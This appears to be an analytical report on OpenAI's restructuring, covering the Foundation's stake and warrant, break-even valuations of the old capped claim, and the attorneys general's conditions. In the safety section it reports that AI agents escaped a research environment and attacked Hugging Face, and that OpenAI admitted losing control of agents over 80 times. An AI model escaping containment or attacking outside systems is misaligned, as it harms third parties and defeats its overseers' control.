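The Foundation might have to choose between a higher share price and its mission, for instance when deciding whether to hold back a profitable but risky model. The warrant increases what the Foundation would gain from a higher price, though its 2.6 billion ordinary shares already give it a far larger interest in the price than the warrant does.

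Like shares, a warrant gives its holder a reason to want a higher price, but it also rewards taking risks in a way that shares don't. Suppose that shortly before October 2040 OpenAI could choose between a cautious plan that would certainly leave its shares at $450 and a gamble with an even chance of leaving them at $800 or $50. The gamble's average price is $425, so an ordinary shareholder who cares only about the average would prefer caution. The Foundation's shares would be worth $1.17 trillion under the cautious plan and an average of $1.105 trillion under the gamble. But a warrant on 1 billion shares would pay nothing at $450 and $300 billion at $800, which adds $150 billion to the gamble's average. That brings the Foundation's average to $1.255 trillion, so it would prefer the gamble, while Microsoft would still prefer caution.

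The example depends on the share price being near the tenfold mark and the warrant being close to expiry. Ten years earlier, or with the shares at twice their starting price, a single decision would be much less likely to determine whether the warrant pays. If only the price in October 2040 counts, the long wait also gives the Foundation less reason to favor products that would lift the price for a year but damage the company later, because a surge that ended before then would earn it nothing from the warrant.

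The incentive to take risks is weaker because the directors making these decisions would not receive the warrant's proceeds themselves, and because a charity that already had a trillion dollars might do less good with each extra billion. But the Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so its willingness to take risks matters more than Microsoft's would.

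## Testing whether the nonprofit got a fair exchange

A year before the deal closed, Taylor promised that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake", Fortune (2024) reported. Checking that promise means comparing the shares and warrant the nonprofit received with the claim on profits it gave up. Outsiders can't price that claim without the full terms of the caps, but they can work out which terms and future outcomes would make the exchange a good one.

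### What the nonprofit gave up

Besides control, the nonprofit held a capped stake, which Not For Private Gain put at about 2 percent, citing a 2023 news report. It also owned everything left once investors and employees had reached their caps. According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a short answer from a research firm, early investors and employees were first in line, followed by Microsoft up to its own cap, and then the nonprofit.

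The value of the nonprofit's residual claim depends on how much everyone ahead of it could collect. The first round's caps added up to just over $10 billion. Later rounds had lower caps but raised far more money. If Microsoft's $13 billion investment was capped at nine times, the top of the "single digits" that Altman mentioned, Microsoft alone could have collected $117 billion.

The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated the total at about $272 billion, according to thezvi, who thought the estimate was low even at the time. OpenAI has raised a lot of money since. Another $40 billion at ten times would add $400 billion, so a total near $1 trillion is possible, though the terms for the later money are unknown.

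The caps may also have grown. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous web page, repeats a report that OpenAI changed them around April 2023 so that they would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. This evidence is weak, but the increase would greatly affect the results of the calculations below.

OpenAI's nonprofit reported in a tax filing that it had no "controlled entities". Rose Chan Loui, who directs a program on nonprofit law at UCLA, inferred that it probably had a right to no more than half of future profits. At the $157 billion valuation of the time, that would have limited the claim to $78.5 billion, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. But a residual claim has no fixed percentage, so even if the nonprofit's share was at most half in 2024, it could later exceed half if profits become very large. Valuation experts told Transformer that they couldn't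 tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

### What it received

In return the nonprofit got the 26 percent stake and the warrant, and it kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

The dollar value of the stake offered to the nonprofit rose much faster than its percentage of the company. In late 2024 the reported offer was $37.5 billion, or 24 percent of a $157 billion company. By January 2025 it was reported as $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain put at 9 to 19 percent, depending on whether one used the old valuation or the one OpenAI was then seeking. The final stake was worth more than three times either offer, mostly because the company's valuation had more than tripled. More importantly, the nonprofit would have lost control of OpenAI under the early offers but kept it under the final one.

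### A break-even calculation

Let V be what OpenAI eventually turns out to be worth to all its owners together, and C the most that the holders of capped claims could collect. Then:

old claim = V − C, if V is above C; otherwise nothing

new claim = 0.26 × V

The two are equal when V = C ÷ 0.74. For example, if C were $1 trillion, the break-even value of V would be about $1.35 trillion.

| OpenAI's eventual value | Old claim | New claim (26%) |
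|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new terms pay the nonprofit more than the old ones when the company is worth less than the break-even value, and less when it is worth more. Their advantage peaks at $260 billion, when the company is worth $1 trillion, but in the last row they pay $6.4 trillion less than the old terms.

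The result moves in proportion to C. With Levine's $272 billion, the break-even value is only $368 billion, which OpenAI had already passed when the deal closed. With $3 trillion it is about $4.05 trillion. (The model leaves out the nonprofit's own small capped stake, which would have paid something even below the break-even value.)

The warrant helps only in the largest outcomes, and even then not by much. If it covers 1 billion shares when the company has 10 billion, as guessed earlier, the Foundation would hold about $2.94 trillion of a $10 trillion company instead of $2.6 trillion. To match the old claim's $9 trillion, the Foundation would need about 64 billion new shares, more than six times the company's total in this example.

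The warrant's actual formula is undisclosed and may be more generous than the one assumed here, which pays little near the tenfold mark. The newsletter Obsolete cited a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" at a $5 trillion valuation. But even $500 billion of extra shares would bring the Foundation's total to about $1.67 trillion at that valuation, compared with $4 trillion under the old terms.

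Dilution raises the break-even value by an amount that depends on the terms new investors would have accepted under the old structure. Suppose the $122 billion raised in March 2026 had come in as ordinary shares while the earlier investors kept their caps. The new investors' 14.3 percent would have come out of both the old claim and the new one, and the break-even value would be $1.58 trillion. If the new investors had instead accepted a cap of five times their money, they would have added $610 billion to C, and the Foundation's 22.3 percent stake would match the old claim at about $2.07 trillion. New money therefore makes the Foundation better off with shares over a wider range of outcomes, although the old claim still pays far more at $10 trillion.

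### Why the unlikely outcomes decide it

OpenAI's latest valuation, $852 billion according to Garfinkle (2026), is below all the break-even values for a C of $1 trillion. This doesn't show that the nonprofit gained from the exchange, because a valuation is roughly an average over many possible futures, and the old claim would have paid out only in the best of them.

At the end of 2025, the company was worth $540 billion and, by the earlier assumption, a dollar to be paid in October 2040 was worth 51 cents. An even chance of the company being worth $600 billion or $1.5 trillion in 2040 would justify that valuation. So would a 10 percent chance of $10 trillion and a 90 percent chance of $56 billion. The Foundation's shares are worth $140 billion in both cases, but with C at $1 trillion, the old claim is worth about $128 billion in the first case and about $460 billion in the second.

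If OpenAI will be worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, a probability of only about 4 percent for the higher value is enough to make the nonprofit's old claim better than its new stake, even with the warrant included.

The old claim resembles a right to buy the entire company for C, so the Black–Scholes formula from the previous section can value it across the whole range of outcomes. The next table uses the same interest rate and dates, and assumes for simplicity that all the caps come due in October 2040.

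| | 30% volatility | 60% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Old claim, caps fixed at $1 trillion | $243 billion | $409 billion |
| Old claim, caps growing 20% a year to $15.4 trillion | $7 billion | $187 billion |
| New shares plus a warrant on 1 billion shares | $145 billion | $168 billion |

If the caps were fixed, the nonprofit gave up much more than it received. If they grew by 20 percent a year, it did very well under the lower volatility assumption and roughly broke even under the higher one. Whether the rumored growth clause existed therefore matters more than whether the Foundation should have received 26 or 30 percent.

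These figures are too rough for an appraisal, but they show a tension in the Foundation's accounts. Valuing the warrant at $26.8 billion makes sense only if OpenAI has a real chance of becoming extremely valuable, and that same chance raises the value of the claim the nonprofit gave up.

A charity might still reasonably prefer the shares. It can sell them years before the old claim would have paid anything, and OpenAI's lawyers named more immediate access to capital as a benefit of the deal. A charity's first $100 billion probably also does more good than its fifth trillion dollars. But OpenAI created the caps in case AGI made one company enormously rich. In that case, many people might also have lost their incomes to AGI, so money for the public could be unusually valuable.

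### Who checked the price

OpenAI's board said when it announced the first plan in December 2024 that independent financial advisers would help determine a fair valuation for the nonprofit's shares, Fortune (2024) reported. After the closing, OpenAI wrote that the board had consulted independent advisers and approved the terms unanimously. OpenAI did not name the advisers or give their conclusions.

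Delaware sought an investment bank to give a separate opinion on the nonprofit's equity after OpenAI and Microsoft had already hired their own banks, according to Zeff (2025), in *Delaware attorney general reportedly hires a bank to evaluate OpenAI’s restructuring plan*. The state chose Moelis & Company. Moelis and the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman supported the state's negotiator in talks with OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

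Moelis was the most independent of the known advisers, since its client, the Delaware Department of Justice, gained nothing from a low price. The department listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among its aims, but its announcement doesn't include Moelis's findings or any commitment about the size of the stake. The state's decision not to object suggests that Moelis found the terms at least acceptable, but it doesn't show whether they were barely acceptable or better than that.

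California's attorney general agreed not to object to the deal "in reliance on" several representations, including that it was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The office did not vouch for the price, and recorded that it was relying solely on information and representations from OpenAI. The representation about fairness is worded much like a fairness opinion, a letter in which a bank states that a price falls within a fair range. Such a letter doesn't mean that the seller got the best price available, and "fair or reasonable" is a looser standard than "fair".

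None of these documents contains a valuation of the old claim, and no bank's analysis appears to be public. Not For Private Gain proposed a sensible test, which would compare the stake and the warrant with the expected value of the old claim. That value would be based on the financial projections OpenAI gave its investors. The group thought the deal was unlikely to pass. The test requires those projections, the schedule of caps and the warrant's terms, none of which OpenAI has made public.

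The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit aired some of the argument but did not produce the missing numbers. Musk's expert witness, Schizer, testified that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly in its dealings with the for-profit and with Microsoft. The Harvard law professor John Coates replied for OpenAI that some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. AFP's *OpenAI co-founder testifies in Musk trial over $30 bn stake* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pointed to the more than $150 billion in equity that the nonprofit now held. Judging whether the exchange was fair would also require a value for the nonprofit's old claim.

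Musk asked for up to $134 billion in damages for the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. That figure is close to the $130 billion stake only by coincidence, and it is not an estimate of what the caps were worth.

### The critics' price and OpenAI's replies

Zvi Mowshowitz put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought a case could be made for over $500 billion. He argued that a fair deal would have left it with more than half the company. His estimate fits the model if the caps (C) are low. If the company is worth $1 trillion and the caps total $272 billion, the old claim pays $728 billion and the new one $260 billion, a gap of $468 billion. If the caps total $1 trillion, the old claim pays nothing. His stronger argument, which holds for either cap total, is that most of the money OpenAI might ever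 make lies in futures where it earns more than $1 trillion.

According to Transformer, OpenAI says the warrant lets the Foundation share in the gains in such futures. That is true, but for any plausible number of shares, the warrant would replace only a small part of what the Foundation would have received under the caps.

Some critics go much further, such as Obsolete, which used the economist Anton Korinek's work on the value of AGI to describe a $30.9 trillion OpenAI, in which nearly everything would have gone to the nonprofit. Mowshowitz himself calls basing a valuation on that figure "deeply silly". A more useful point from the same newsletter is that investors had little reason to fight for the removal of caps they never expected to reach. OpenAI's lawyers explained the change differently, saying that investors and employees wanted conventional, easily understood equity. Both motives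 could have applied, and either would have given the nonprofit leverage to ask for more.

When the stake was still expected to be about $100 billion, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* proposed a different way to set the price. The group argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between $500 billion and what OpenAI would be worth with the caps still in place. If a capped OpenAI were worth $300 billion, the minimum would be $200 billion, or 40 percent.

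Nobody can observe the value of the capped company, so the method needs an estimate as uncertain as C. The method also sets a high minimum because it would give the nonprofit the whole difference, leaving investors with no gain from the change. Part of that difference would come from easier fundraising rather than from money the nonprofit gave up.

### Musk's bid as a price marker

In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI. The coalition that petitioned California two months later cited the bid when it asked for a proper valuation of the charity's assets.

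The offer was more than three times the $30 billion stake that OpenAI was reportedly considering at the time, which made the first plan look bad. It is much less informative about the final plan, because the result depends on which valuation is used. The bid equaled 62 percent of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation from October 2024, a share that would be worth $310 billion at the October 2025 valuation. But it equaled only 29 percent of the $340 billion valuation that OpenAI was seeking from investors in early 2025, a share that would be worth $143 billion in October. The Foundation's $130 billion stake looks like a bargain for investors by the first measure and about right by the second.

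The bid was also for control, which the Foundation did not sell in October. OpenAI called the offer irrelevant for that reason, and also called it a sham by a competitor. Musk's lawyers had lent the second charge some support by saying he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. Still, OpenAI took the threat of a takeover seriously enough to consider special voting rights for the nonprofit, according to Fortune (2025). Even a sincere bid would show only what one buyer would pay for control and profits together.

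### Control, bargaining and the need for money

People already disagreed in 2024 about whether the nonprofit deserved payment for control. Karen Blackistone, a lawyer at an investment firm, told Transformer that the law did not require a separate payment for it. Loui and the UCLA law professor Jill Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost. Mowshowitz had estimated that control alone was worth 20 to 40 percent of the company.

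OpenAI replies that the nonprofit kept control and so was owed no payment for it. That largely answers the claim for 20 to 40 percent, which would be the price of giving up control completely, but it leaves a smaller claim for the loss of some control. Not For Private Gain describes the nonprofit's new powers as a significant downgrade from its earlier control at management level. An appraiser would normally put a price on such a change, but no public account of the deal does.

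Critics also distrust the people who did the bargaining. Loui said that in an ideal process the charity's own valuation lawyers would argue against those of the company and its investors. She doubted this board would do that, because the members who had tried to slow things down were gone. OpenAI can cite its advisers, a board with a majority of independent directors, and Delaware's separate review. The review is the strongest answer, because nearly all the directors who approved the price for the charity were also going to sit on the company's board. Public Citizen wanted the payment to go to new, independent charities, but that would change who spends the money without raising the price.

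OpenAI's main defense of the exchange, which its lawyers gave California, is that the old structure kept investors away. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that capping returns at 100 times the investment does not really limit fundraising. His argument is persuasive for the first round but less so for later ones, when the caps were far lower and the company was already valued at hundreds of billions of dollars.

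Mowshowitz objected more persuasively that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors while keeping the caps on existing investors' returns. The likely obstacle was Microsoft, which could block the restructuring and stood to gain from the removal of its own cap. If so, part of what the nonprofit gave up went to securing Microsoft's consent and had little to do with attracting new money.

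Coates defended outside investment at the trial with a similar argument about growth. He preferred 30 percent of $200 billion to a much larger share of a much smaller company, according to *John Coates, OpenAI’s expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026). The break-even model shows how much smaller the company would have to be for the exchange to be worthwhile. If OpenAI ends up worth $2 trillion under the new terms, the Foundation gets $520 billion. With C at $1 trillion, the old claim would have paid the same at a company value of $1.52 trillion. The exchange was worthwhile in this case if keeping the caps would have cost OpenAI more than about a quarter of its value, which is believable for a company that depends heavily on raising money. If OpenAI ends up worth $10 trillion, the exchange was worthwhile only if keeping the caps would have left it below about $3.9 trillion.

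## Checking the attorneys general's conditions

The two attorneys general allowed the exchange on written conditions, some of which outsiders can check more easily than the price. California's are in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit, dated 27 October 2025. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The terms overlap so much that Not For Private Gain counted them as one set of 20 concessions and matched most of the paragraph numbers between the two documents. The table follows that matching.

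| Condition | California | Delaware | What would show that OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | ¶2 | ¶1 | The company's certificate of incorporation |
| The company has the same mission as the Foundation | ¶3 | ¶2 | Both certificates of incorporation |
| Major changes need the Foundation's consent | ¶7 | probably ¶5 | The company's certificate and any amendments |
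| Directors consider only the mission on safety | ¶8 | ¶6 | The certificate, then board minutes |
| The safety committee has an approval right and can halt releases | ¶9, ¶11 | ¶7, ¶9 | The committee's contract with the company and records of its decisions |
| The Foundation gets staff, research and models free | ¶13 | ¶11 | The services agreement and a record of requests |
| The company reports publicly every year | ¶17 | ¶15 | A published report |
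| Directors and executives meet the state regularly | ¶18 | ¶16 | Dates and agendas |
| The state gets 21 days' notice of certain changes | ¶19 | ¶17 | Dated notices |

We guessed from the numbering which California paragraph corresponds to Delaware's paragraph 5. It could be paragraph 6 or 7, but 7 seems more likely because paragraph 6 concerns charitable assets in California, which Delaware had little reason to copy.

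Certificates of incorporation are public, so anyone can check whether the Foundation still has its formal powers. Evidence of how OpenAI uses those powers is mostly in minutes, contracts and meetings that only OpenAI and the two attorneys general's offices see. Claims that OpenAI has "complied" usually rest on the public filings.

The parties to the California memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed for the nonprofit, and the PBC did not sign in its own right. A clause that the PBC "will" do something is therefore the nonprofit's promise that the PBC will do it, and the nonprofit may have to use its control of the PBC to keep that promise.

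### Control

Paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Foundation's board "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. It also lets the Foundation's board remove them, but does not describe that power as sole. This matters because shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the company's board this way in any twelve months.

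With 26 percent of the votes, the Foundation cannot block such a vote alone. Assuming one vote per share and a threshold of two-thirds of all shares, the other owners would need about 90 percent of their own votes. Once all the March 2026 money has arrived, the Foundation's stake will be 22.3 percent and the other owners would need 86 percent. If the Foundation sold down to 10 percent, they would need 74 percent. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so investors could not install their own candidates, but a director who put the mission ahead of investors' returns could risk removal.

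Under paragraph 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its governance guidelines or its stated mission, to sell itself or its main assets, or to issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval for changes that would single out the Class N holder for worse treatment, and for most new shares that carry a vote on electing directors. The rule on new voting shares has an exception for Class B shares, such as those the company issues to buy another business. The memorandum doesn't explain what votes Class B shares carry, so a reader would have to check the certificate to judge how much the exception matters.

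All these rights last only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and paragraph 2 lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to give them up. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control, which requires notice to the state under paragraph 19. The state would then have three weeks to respond, but the memorandum gives it no veto.

The two states describe the mission slightly differently. In California's version, the nonprofit's mission "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which could mean merely that it had not changed on the closing date. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary says the mission will remain in place afterwards. Both states describe the company as using the principles in the OpenAI Charter, the organization's 2018 statement of how it would pursue its mission, and California's paragraph 4 also requires the company to publish the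 Charter. The Charter includes a commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter a key concession, but Not For Private Gain points out that this commitment would bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate, which it is not.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, accuses OpenAI of quietly removing safety from its mission statement. Whether that would breach the mission clause may depend on which document changed. Paragraph 3 protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which Delaware described in October 2025 as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. A new mission statement in another document could be a bad sign without breaking paragraph 3. Amending the certificate would be much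 more serious.

The two states' conditions on separating the boards also differ slightly. California's paragraph 14 requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the safety committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Delaware asked for two such directors, including the chair, and its summary omits the word "current". The Foundation met the deadline by appointing a new director in September 2026. That satisfies Delaware's wording, but arguably not California's if "current" meant somebody already on the board in October 2025. That is a strict reading, though, and the *Report Card* treats the appointment as sufficient. The report was written by critics looking for breaches, so its conclusion that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, though not their intent, is decent evidence of formal compliance.

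### Safety

A PBC's directors usually balance several interests, but paragraph 8 requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. California's wording places this duty on "the PBC Board" and Delaware's on "the PBC directors". The difference probably has no practical effect, though Delaware's wording might make it slightly easier to hold an individual director responsible for a vote.

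Suppose that releasing a model in June instead of September would bring in $2 billion, and that three more months of testing would reduce a serious risk. The directors are allowed to consider the $2 billion if they treat the release date as a commercial issue, but not if it is a safety issue. Their decision could therefore depend on who classifies the question. Paragraph 8 helps by covering every action and decision of the Safety and Security Committee's members in that role, so the committee can bring a subject under the rule by taking it up. Not For Private Gain faults the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

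Paragraphs 9 and 11 set out the committee's powers. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. But the approval right has to be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the recapitalization, and the committee's authority comes from a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. California, but not the public, is entitled to a copy of the contract and to advance notice of material changes in the committee's authority.

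An attack in July 2026 tested these arrangements. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the preceding weeks, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

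The power to halt a release, which is the one most often quoted, would not have helped because the models were unreleased. Other powers could have helped, since paragraph 9 covers safety practices in "model development" as well as deployment, and the safeguards in paragraph 11 could include a stop to testing. The attack shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but not whether the committee had the information to act or whether anybody broke the memorandum. To judge the committee, one would need to know what OpenAI told it before July, whether it had approved the test environment, and what it ordered afterwards.

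The *Report Card* goes further and describes the memorandum as requiring the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, but no paragraph does so. Not For Private Gain had recommended full-time staff and outside experts, because part-time directors could hardly oversee a company with thousands of employees alone. That is good advice, and the attorneys general can fairly be criticized for leaving it out, but OpenAI can't breach a condition they didn't impose. It is easy to confuse what critics asked for in 2025 with what the states obtained, and checking the paragraph number usually catches the mistake.

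### Resources

Under paragraph 13, the company must provide, free of charge, the services and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. These include research, intellectual property, AI models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. Delaware's summary lists much the same access but does not mention that it is free.

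This could be worth more than the Foundation's grants, which were $41 million for 2025. For example, if 50 OpenAI employees who cost $1 million a year each worked full time for the Foundation, the company would be contributing $50 million a year. Those employee figures are made up, and OpenAI has not published the services agreement or what the Foundation has requested. The same clause also protects the company by requiring that any access to advanced research or intellectual property preserve its value. The Foundation therefore probably could not give away a leading model if doing so would destroy the model's commercial value.

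A record of what the Foundation requested, what the company supplied and how any disagreement ended would be evidence of compliance. A large volume of free services would not by itself be a good sign, because a charity that relies on a company's employees may find it harder to supervise that company.

### Oversight

Paragraph 17 is the easiest oversight condition for the public to check. It requires the company to publish "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". The first year after the memorandum was signed ended on 27 October 2026, although OpenAI could argue that a report by the end of December would cover the calendar year. As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have published a report labelled as meeting this condition, but it may have published one under a less obvious title. An ordinary product announcement or financial statement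 would be a poor substitute.

The memorandum doesn't specify what the report must contain or require an outside audit, so a report with little detail could satisfy its wording. Not For Private Gain called for disclosures about the warrant's terms, the safety committee's mandate, and how OpenAI would carry out the Charter's promise to assist a rival. Outsiders would learn far more from a report on those subjects than from a list of products that help people.

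The regular meetings required by paragraph 18 are private, and neither side has to publish dates, agendas or minutes. Members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide "timely information" about its operations.

Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Under paragraph 20, an incomplete notice does not count as filed, and the state can hire experts to review the transaction at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's summary mentions only "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance" and gives no number of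 days.

Paragraph 19 does not require notice of new funding rounds, so the March 2026 round could reduce the Foundation's percentage without any notice under that paragraph. It apparently does not require notice of an ordinary stock market listing either, as long as the listing does not affect the Class N shares. No notice under paragraph 19 appears to be public. OpenAI may have had no reason to send one, and the memorandum does not require the state to publish the notices it receives.

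The public follow-up from both offices has come through investigations. California announced a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, then served a subpoena at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware served its own subpoena about a year after approving the deal (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

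In mid-November California sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. But the complaint also says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The *Report Card* acknowledges that OpenAI had also made several other incidents public in September and asked California's governor for stronger safety rules.

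The alleged obstruction, if it occurred, is hard to reconcile with the promise of timely information in paragraph 18. But the memorandum gives the state an explicit right to demand information only when the state is reviewing one of the four changes that require notice. To get information about an accident in a research environment, the state relied on its subpoena power, which it had before the deal.

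### What the memorandum leaves out

The California memorandum sets no minimum payout, no timetable for spending and no minimum size for the Foundation's economic stake. It does not bar the Foundation from selling its ordinary shares. It also does not include the $25 billion pledge, which OpenAI announced the day after the memorandum's date.

In an earlier letter to California's attorney general, sent in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) made a broader promise that nonprofit control would ensure that charitable funding was "prioritized, sustained, and commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits". This promise did not become a condition, which would have let the state compare the growth of the Foundation's giving with the growth of the company's revenue. Under paragraph 25, the memorandum contains all the agreed terms, and no other understandings on the subject bind the parties. The state therefore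 could not easily enforce the letter as part of the deal, though the letter can still embarrass OpenAI.

Because of these omissions, the Foundation could hold $190 billion in shares and keep giving away $41 million a year, about 0.02 percent of their value, without breaking any numerical rule in the memorandum. The company could also double its share count by issuing shares to others, which would cut the Foundation's stake from 22.3 percent to 11.15 percent. The Foundation could also sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's board through its Class N shares.

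Paragraphs 5 and 6 offer some protection in such cases. They require the Foundation's directors to act with loyalty and care toward the mission and the public beneficiaries, and to have the Foundation carry out its charitable purpose. An attorney general could argue that a board had failed in those duties if it gave away almost nothing for a decade. But the directors could reply that they were waiting for the shares to grow in value, and a court would have no agreed amount of giving to judge them by.

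Some of the omissions are defensible. A ban on selling ordinary shares would preserve the stake but prevent the Foundation from using it to fund grants. A rigid minimum stake could also force the Foundation to buy shares whenever the company raised money. The lack of any payout rule or spending timetable is harder to defend, because the attorneys general could have set a low minimum payout or allowed several years before the requirement took effect.

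Delaware's document is unlikely to fill these gaps. Its official summary mentions provisions to help the nonprofit "sustain its mission far into the future", but the commitments it lists include no payout, timetable or floor. Not For Private Gain cites 17 of Delaware's paragraphs (1 to 4, 6 to 9 and 11 to 19) and pairs each with one in the California memorandum. The group also treats the $25 billion as OpenAI's own announcement and notes that the Foundation's percentage could fall. Any financial condition unique to Delaware would have to be in a paragraph the group did not cite, so paragraphs 5 and 10, and any after 19, are the ones to read first.

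### Did the states get enough?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defended OpenAI's recapitalization on the day the deal closed. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says a year and a half of investigation and negotiation secured concessions that "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". Bonta also cited the priority given to safety and OpenAI's commitment to stay in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, stressed a governance structure that "requires primacy for safety and security".

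The text supports Jennings's claim better than Bonta's claim about assets. Paragraph 8 gives directors a duty that ordinary PBC directors don't have. Paragraph 6, on charitable purpose, mostly restates what the law already required of the nonprofit. Paragraph 1 also qualifies the promise to stay in California, making it subject to the directors' duties and the board's ability to advance the mission.

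CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reports critics' concerns that the company could still end up controlling the charity. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both boards. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, but wanted to know who would sit on it and how active they would be. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit.

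Weissman's argument is about past behavior, so evidence that the Foundation had overruled the company on something expensive would answer it, but a list of formal powers does not. Bartlett's questions are more useful for monitoring the deal because they have factual answers, even if OpenAI has not made all the answers public.

Not For Private Gain gives the attorneys general more credit, since the original plan would have ended nearly all their oversight of the business. The nonprofit has less control over commercial decisions than it had before 2025, so the states can oversee fewer of those decisions through it. But the states now have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings to attend.

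Bonta's November lawsuit is good evidence that he was willing to act against OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that the 2025 conditions gave him the means to do so. He had promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI when the deal closed, and he sued within 13 months. The statutes named on the complaint's first page concern unfair competition and public nuisance, however, and California can use them against companies that no charity controls.

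### Who can go to court

Under paragraph 24, disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The November suit is in the same court, but it is not necessarily a suit to enforce the memorandum. The memorandum sets no fines or automatic penalties for a missed report or an undisclosed change, so the state would have to ask a judge for a remedy. The parties can end the memorandum by mutual written consent, without consulting the public.

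Either attorney general could also sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting their duties to its mission, without relying on the memorandum. The directors might have neglected those duties, for example, by keeping company directors who undermine the mission or by approving a dangerous release for commercial reasons. Such a suit would act on the company indirectly, by making the Foundation's directors use their powers. The Foundation, as a large shareholder, could also sue the company's directors, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on the company's board and could be defendants.

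Ordinary members of the public have neither route. They can petition the attorney general, as the coalition whose petition appears on the San Francisco Foundation's website did in April 2025. The coalition cited a 1999 California decision for the principle that the attorney general is "authorized and required" to see that charitable assets serve their purpose. Critics can therefore argue that the office has a legal duty to act, but in practice it decides which cases to bring.

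The broader EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which has more than 50 member groups, tried to reopen the matter in May 2026. It asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of OpenAI's compliance, and suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts during his original investigation, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Under paragraph 22, Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts, so he could argue that the promise no longer holds if it did.

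That argument applies less well to later conduct. Russell reported in The Sacramento Bee that the coalition had also asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras as self-dealing. The *Report Card* values the contract at $20 billion, dates its signing to about two months after the memorandum, and lists OpenAI leaders who held Cerebras shares. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the contract before the deal unless talks were already under way. The contract is more relevant to paragraph 16, which requires robust conflict-of-interest policies. A check of compliance would look for evidence that the people with shares stayed out of the decision.

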